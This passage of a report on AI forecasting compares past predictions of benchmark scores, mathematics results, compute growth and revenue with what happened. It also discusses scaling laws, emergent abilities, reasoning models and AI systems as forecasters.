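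Steinhardt then began forecasting too, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares those forecasts with the results for June 2023. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, both close to the middle of the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did about as well, but the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt had written down the reasons for the forecast in advance, including the likely sources of improvement and how much each might add. Most of those improvements happened, although Steinhardt had forgotten that companies usually train larger models on more data. Two questions are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a forecaster who has been badly wrong can improve within a year.

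Metaculus ran a larger tournament on AI progress, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each outcome fell within the crowd's predicted range. Over all 69 questions, the outcomes were spread evenly across the ranges, as they should be if a crowd is unbiased. But the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark questions measured AI progress at all. One set, for example, asked about a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

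The crowd was also not very accurate. On about 30% of the questions, it did worse than a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers. It was no more accurate on questions closing within a year than on those closing in about two years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants also tried to persuade one another to change their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did.

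The biggest surprise was AI's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think earned an officially certified gold-medal score of 35 out of 42. An experimental OpenAI model got the same score from former medallists who graded its proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores were (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, where 1 is the worst score.

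Participants also underestimated AI on three language benchmarks, so the evidence isn't limited to one bad score. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So these forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The two green technologies needed new plants and paying customers, while companies could raise an AI benchmark score by training a better model.

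Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters failed to beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still did not beat extending the trend. The institute attributes these results to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores were rising fast.

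Some of the participants' assumptions about AI investment were already hard to reconcile with the trend in 2022. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts with those of the research group Epoch AI. Superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by about 6–11% a year and experts expected 6–20%, while Epoch AI estimated 34–91%. Some teams had argued that training costs had been stable for years and that faster growth could not last.

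The institute also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserve the most trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. Answering short-range questions well may be a different skill from judging risks decades ahead. The 38 questions, on subjects from hydrogen to bioweapons, may also be a poor test of judgement about AI. The next questions resolve in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists by then.

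### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, at least for benchmarks. At the start of that year, 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI, answered a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was nearly exact on two of the survey's five benchmarks and fairly close on two more.

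The exception was Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, where the median forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of cyberattacks. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, partly because they expected companies to train specifically for it.

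The forecasters' success on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, owed a lot to a late announcement. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already beat the median of the forecasts made before the announcement, a year before the date they were for. Later forecasts were much higher, and the final median of 40% was almost exactly right.

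The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but even with the correct one, the fastest growth rates that many respondents used would have given only about $19 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so the 2025 results are little evidence of which group is right.

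In April and May 2026, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, asked for forecasts of the longest software task that any AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length was measured by how long a skilled human needs. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours. Experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3, according to the Institute. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters had expected this doubling to take about eight months, but it took less than three weeks.

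One well-known forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, instead overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this preliminary figure to about 75%. A development that the scenario placed a year ahead would take about 18 months to arrive at 65% of the predicted pace and 16 months at 75%.

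Individual results varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The aggregate depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Grouping them by category first gives 58–66% of the predicted pace, while averaging the individual predictions gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower range. Progress on time horizons almost exactly matched the pace in their original model, but was only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. They were grading their own work, though they published a spreadsheet of every prediction for others to check.

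| Forecasters | Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | Accuracy on altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Cost of renewable hydrogen per kilogram, 2024 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| AI Digest survey | RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is the human expert level), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
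| AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | OSWorld (simple computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
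| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

### Benjamin Todd's review of his own errors

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group that had been too optimistic, though slightly. Someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

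Todd was more bullish than most of the panel, but he still underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026. AI reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from programming contests, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% at the end of 2025. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon for the end of 2026 still looked on track in October, while his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies looked too high. Like most forecasters, he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

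He gives two main reasons why some of his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of benchmark curves. On a steady curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%.

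The second mistake has a large effect on forecasts of FrontierMath scores. One way to avoid it is to work with odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, the score rose from 2% to 40.7%, so the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, or about 34-fold. If the odds had kept growing at that rate, the score would have reached 91% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Adding the same number of percentage points each month gives a forecast of only 70% for that date.

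However, this calculation starts from the score before o3. Starting from o3's 24%, which came days or weeks later, the same method gives 55%. Both starting points were defensible at the end of 2025, and no one could tell from the scores which was better.

### The missed progress in mathematics

Forecasters underestimated AI most clearly in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 thought AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. That would be 28 years earlier than the median forecast, although formally validating the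 result could take several years.

Signs that the date was wrong appeared before September. In 2024, AI systems won only a silver medal at the olympiad, working for days on problems that human experts had translated into machine-readable code. AI systems won gold medals a year later. Even so, *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025), published a month after the gold medals, described AI solving major conjectures as "a distant prospect".

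In January 2026, AI proved several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures, but they were mostly easy ones that few people had tried, and one was a problem from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In May, AI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) would have recommended the disproof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, "without any hesitation", and thought that no earlier AI proof had come close. The same contributor bet that progress would not soon level off. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that in July Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would surpass humans at mathematics within a few years.

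Forecasters adjusted too slowly to this news. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked its experts an easier question, whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd gave the event a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In the summer of 2026, when the unit distance result was already public, the best human and AI forecasters still put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). It abandoned the prediction within months, though the case turned out to be less clear than it had seemed.

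A few people did expect such results. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted them in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but so many public figures make bold predictions about AI that one success is hard to tell from luck.

Todd says he was wrong because he had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. There was still a gap in autumn 2026, when AI had almost finished FrontierMath but had solved only ten of 49 open problems that the benchmark's makers had also collected, five of them alone and five with human help, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The ten included one of the three problems that the makers had rated as potential breakthroughs, but only two of the 18 rated as solid results. These numbers are small, but they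 suggest that a problem's importance to mathematicians is a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI. That makes the order in which AI solves problems harder to forecast than the overall pace. The pace was fast. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed papers in which AI had made a substantial contribution and counted 717 named open problems, of which 103 were still open and 93 partly resolved.

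### Were the forecasters unlucky or biased?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the factors that make AI more dangerous, because capabilities often appear sooner than experts expect. But unpredictable events should surprise forecasters in both directions. If capabilities mostly arrive earlier than expected, forecasters have a bias they can correct by expecting faster progress.

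Revisions to longer-range forecasts also suggest a bias toward late dates. Forecasters who use evidence well can't predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to move to an earlier date, they should do so now. But the median date for human-level AI has moved earlier in every new round of the AI Impacts survey, by two years in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in 2024, according to Portfolio. Three revisions in the same direction could happen by chance, but the one in 2023 was very large.

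Misses on several questions may reflect a single error. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave the four AI outcomes chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about one in 32,000, and the fact that they did would be strong evidence that the forecasts were poor. But the same advances in language models improved all four results. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of all four would be 2.3%, the same as that of the least likely one. The actual chance implied by the forecasts is somewhere between these two figures, but nobody knows where.

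Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement among forecasting experts. Some think that forecasters were unlucky once, during unusually fast progress between 2022 and 2026, and expect the pace to return to normal. Others think that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start with how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the present. With AI, people who reasoned from the principle that more computing power reliably gives better models have forecast more accurately. If progress slows in the next few years, the first group will look right, but so far it has had to explain a new forecasting miss every year.

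The errors also went in both directions. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, computing hardware and public concern about AI, and *AI 2027* was too fast overall. Shifting every forecast toward faster progress by a fixed amount would have made these worse. Such a correction seems justified mainly for benchmark scores in areas where AI companies invest heavily. Even there, its size has to keep changing, because the AI Digest respondents were close for 2025 but forecasters were again too slow the following year.

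Much of this record fits an argument from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular. For example, FrontierMath scores rose fairly steadily when measured in odds, but forecasters could not have used any trend to predict which famous problem AI would solve next.

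Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from ignorance, which better forecasters could reduce. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts sports, where leagues work hard to keep results uncertain, with the question of whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, which someone who fully understood AI and economics might be able to answer almost with certainty. This is a conjecture, and it is weakest where the answer depends on what companies and governments choose to do. Still, a wide range in a 2026 forecast reflects what people know now, and the future itself may be less uncertain than the range suggests.

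### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters can also be overconfident. In late 2024, Carlini asked readers to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030, giving a 90% interval for each. Before any of the outcomes were known, Carlini (2025) showed in *AI forecasting retrospective* that the readers were overconfident. On a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them. Readers could have entered the full range from 0 to 100. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

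Calibration seems to improve with practice. Steinhardt and the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave almost the same median forecast for the 2024 MATH score, but Steinhardt left more room for a very high score. Steinhardt attributes this to practice and says that most new forecasters make their 95% intervals too narrow.

LEAP's forecasts show how much wider the ranges might need to be. On average, about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each person's forecast and half from disagreement between people. An expert who thought the other panelists were equally well informed would have to include both, which would double the variance of their forecast and make their range about 40% wider, since width grows with the square root of the variance. Most panelists evidently trust their own judgement more than the other panelists'.

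### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI systems as forecasters, usually on questions about politics, economics and current events. These tests can mislead when they ask about past events, because the system may have seen the answers in its training data or may find them in an online search. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes several ways this can happen and warns that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting. The best tests therefore use questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

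Metaculus runs a test called FutureEval, in which a team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by an average of 20 points per question. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points, a gap too small to show which team was better, since the margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37 (*FutureEval Spring Results*). By summer the gap was 0.26 points, though professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February 2026, it projected that AI would pass the professionals by mid-2027.

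On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One person in Texas built the winning bot in under 150 hours. One company charges a few dollars for an AI forecast and produces it in ten minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week.

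The strongest claim, that AI has caught up with superforecasters, is still disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems on the institute's own benchmark were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

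Critics also object to the questions. Many come from prediction markets, and the systems can see the market price. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, argues that many of the questions need only a database lookup and that the best systems might just be repeating market prices. *The copier line* tested the second claim and found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than the price they were shown, and that none had clearly beaten it. On this evidence, matching the superforecasters on the market questions is much less impressive than it sounds, because a system could do it by copying the price.

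The longest of these contests run for months, and AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them over several years. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about 2025, they also did worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the economy.

AI forecasters have so far had the same trouble as human forecasters in predicting AI progress. The 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026 came from both human and AI forecasters. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that when people tell an AI forecaster to assume fast progress, it raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences.

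## Computing power, new methods and the capabilities they produce

Computing power is the easiest part of AI progress to forecast, because companies order chips and build data centres many months before they use them. The resulting capabilities are much harder to forecast, because more computing power improves different abilities at different rates and researchers keep finding new ways to use it.

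### How fast computing power is growing

In late October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and any slowdown may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

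The growth rate of computing power depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. Running agents depends on chips' memory and the links between chips as well as on raw speed.

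Over four years, 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies computing power by 39, and fourfold annual growth multiplies it by 256. Past forecasts of computing power and of spending on it have missed in both directions, some too high and others too low.

### What could break the trend

Money is the most obvious limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that annual spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations.

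So far, investors have been willing to lend. In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of loans for the project, $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres. Broadcom and Google, which benefit from the sales, promised to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without such a promise, but demanded 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. However, Anthropic's revenue had grown about fivefold by May 2026, so nobody has yet seen how these lenders behave when a leading AI company's revenue disappoints.

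Chip supply will probably matter more in a few years. Anthropic and OpenAI used about 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started with 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry. To keep up fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

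Data centres also need electricity. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company has forecast more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Sites with a large grid connection and permits are scarce, so Anthropic's partners are building at five places at once. Companies must also buy capacity before they know how much their customers will want. In spring 2026, Anthropic had too little capacity, and paying customers ran into usage limits and outages, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

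Two other limits apply only to training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that there isn't enough text for a training run many orders of magnitude larger than xAI's Grok 4 run, the largest known at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. AI-generated text could fill the gap, but would probably change how models improve with scale. The second limit is the length of training runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If companies stop lengthening their runs, growth could slow after 2027 unless they use more chips.

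None of these limits would stop progress suddenly. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would keep adding new chips to the ones they already have. Forecasters can foresee all of these limits, but can't easily tell which will take effect first.

### The scaling law

Language models begin their training by predicting the next piece of text, a stage that researchers call pre-training. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its developers use more computing power. The curve is a scaling law:

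L = a·C^(−b)

The error L falls as the computing power C used in training grows, following L = aC^(−b), where a is a constant and b determines how quickly the error falls. With b = 0.05, close to the value that Kaplan and colleagues found, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) = 0.89. A hundred times the computing power cuts it by about 21%. Halving the error takes about a million (2²⁰) times the computing power.

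The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the text that came next. An error of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%, and cutting it by 11% raises the probability to 17%. The formula works only if developers increase model size and the amount of training text along with computing power. Later versions add a constant for the part of human writing that no model could predict.

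Because b is so small, a forecaster who is very unsure about computing power can still predict the error well. The table assumes that the computing power used for training grows by the same factor as the computing power available.

| Growth in computing power per year | Total growth over four years | Fall in prediction error (b = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5-fold | 8% |
| 2.5-fold | 39-fold | 17% |
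| 4-fold | 256-fold | 24% |
| 5-fold | 625-fold | 28% |

### Why a smooth fall in error does not reveal new abilities

A model's prediction error is a poor guide to what the model can do, because it is an average over all kinds of text and any particular ability affects only a tiny part of that text. Suppose that one piece of text in 100,000 is the answer to a long sum, and that a model goes from nearly always getting these sums wrong to nearly always getting them right. Its error on those answers might fall from 7 to 0.1, but the average would fall by only 0.00007, too small a change to see on a graph.

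*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%) of the tasks it examined. On the others, performance sometimes fell as models got larger, rose and then fell, or showed no trend. Changing the training text or the experimental set-up could change the relationship between error and performance.

Error and ability are still closely linked. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they have the same error, even if they differ in size and design. But forecasters learn which abilities go with a given error only after someone has trained a model that reaches it. Companies also change their data from one model to the next, which breaks the link.

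### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three-digit addition and writing short programs as examples of such jumps, and notes that Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities. If the jumps are real, nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

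In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly right answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces their comparison, in which sharp jumps in accuracy become smooth curves when the researchers measure the probability that models give to each piece of the correct answer.

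A task with ten steps shows how this happens. Suppose that every step must succeed and that each has the same, independent chance of success. If that chance is 80%, the model completes the whole task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time. A researcher who counts only finished tasks therefore sees a model go from nearly useless to reliable, even though its success rate per step rose only from 80% to 99%.

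Schaeffer and colleagues were right that someone who measures success on each step can forecast many jumps in ability. But users care about the whole task, and a small error in forecasting the steps becomes a large error in forecasting the task. If a forecaster expects 91% success per step and the true figure is 95%, they will predict that the model completes a ten-step task 39% of the time instead of 60%. So abilities can still arrive by surprise even if nothing inside the model changes suddenly.

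Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites a sudden improvement that Steinhardt found in French-to-English translation, measured by a score that gives partial credit. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes from work up to 2026 that well-chosen measures remove some but not all of the irregularity. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that "emergent" has also come to cover abilities that nobody deliberately trained a model to have. The argument about scoring does not apply to those abilities.

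Better forecasting tools may help. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its error on individual pieces of text. The network's predictions for 66 tasks were wrong by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. The method works only for tasks that already have a test and results from earlier models.

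Often nobody has thought to test for the abilities that later matter. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, cites a 2016 magazine table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and could not do. The table left out answering questions, programming, mathematics and generating images, the abilities that mattered most nine years later. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne made a similar mistake in a 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over. They assumed that programmers would have to write rules for every situation a computer might face, but language models soon worked without such rules.

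Erdil concludes that extending past results works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but fails for tasks it can't do at all. For those, he would start from the task's difficulty, using the human brain as a guide. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in chips and predicted human-level AI in 2029. In 2012, the economist Robin Hanson asked experts how far the field had come in 20 years, extended their answers and estimated that human-level AI would take a century or more. Kurzweil's prediction now looks much better than Hanson's, but one comparison doesn't prove that his method is generally better.

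### How reasoning models broke the trend

New training methods are another source of surprise because they can raise a model's abilities without much extra computing power. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. After pre-training, developers give the model difficult problems and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can check the answers.

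*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the method's value as the extra pre-training computing power an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's scores. On three science and mathematics tests, the ordinary model would have needed roughly ten times as much, although the estimates ranged from one to 100 times. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the cost. Training computing power usually grows fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 17 months, and companies got more than a year of progress almost at once. Their rivals and outside forecasters could not have seen this gain in data on chips.

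The gain depended heavily on the task. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and reasoning models were hardly better at creative writing or at working out where a photograph was taken. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes research showing that training after the first stage creates large differences between models that used similar amounts of computing power. Forecasters can therefore infer less about a model from the computing power that went into it than they could in 2022.

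### Why forecasters doubted the faster trend

In early 2025, forecasters had only a few reasoning models to judge from, and there were good arguments for opposite conclusions. OpenAI had used ten times as much computing power for o3's reasoning training as for that of o1, which came only four months earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies were still spending very little on this stage and could make big gains quickly. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* also predicted much better results as companies raised their budgets.

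But companies can make such fast increases only while reasoning training uses relatively little computing power. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations for the reasoning training of its R1 model, while the largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶. Slightly more than two tenfold increases would close that gap, which would take less than a year at one increase every three to five months. After that, reasoning training could grow only as fast as training in general, about fourfold a year. Developers might also run out of suitable problems, or find that skill at mathematics does not carry over to tasks whose answers can't be checked.

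Reasoning models improve with more reinforcement learning, and also with more computing power to work out each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to show that matching the gain from 100 times more computing power per answer typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies can't repeat such an increase for long, so Ord expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to come from spending far more on each answer. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. At that rate, providing 100 times more computing power per answer would take about three years, even if people asked no more questions.

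### What Epoch AI has found since

The faster trend continued. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models, compared with 6 among earlier models.

The difference was large after only two years. Extending the older trend to mid-September 2026 gives a best score of about 145. Someone who averaged the two rates in September 2024, as Todd often did, would have expected about 157. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166, almost exactly on the newer trend, which Epoch AI had fitted to models released up to June.

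Reasoning models did not speed up progress on every measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, time horizons (the length of task that AI can complete) and a set of mathematics tests. Progress on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, followed a single straight line, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures rely mostly on mathematics and programming, so they may overstate how much AI has improved elsewhere.

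Epoch AI also could not determine the shape of the new trend. Two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, predicted the results best, but for each measure, some curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well. The lines and curves give very different forecasts for 2030, and the data do not show which forecast to use.

The cause of the change is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change in the index to April 2024, months before o1-preview was released. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that time horizons began to grow faster in February or March 2024, rather than in October as Epoch AI had estimated, and that several models without reasoning training already fit the faster trend. Companies adopted several new practices within a few months of each other, including more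 reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. If reasoning training caused the change, progress might slow once that method can't be improved much further, but there is less reason to expect a slowdown if the cause was a broader set of improvements.

The newer trend gives a score of about 170 for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next leading model. That interval assumes the trend continues. The older trend gave an interval of 129 to 139 for mid-December 2024, but OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 143.

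### Do present methods suffice?

Researchers disagree about how far present methods can go, which Sarma and colleagues consider one of the main reasons AGI forecasts differ. The most confident believe companies can reach human-level AI by scaling up pre-training and reinforcement learning. Amodei and many researchers at OpenAI lean this way. They note that each increase in computing power has so far produced better models.

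Many academics doubt that scaling up current approaches will produce AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known sceptic. He argues that a system trained to predict text does not learn how the physical world works, and that a young child takes in far more information through its eyes than a language model gets from text. LeCun wants systems that learn an internal model of the world, largely from video, and use it to plan. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that develops them.

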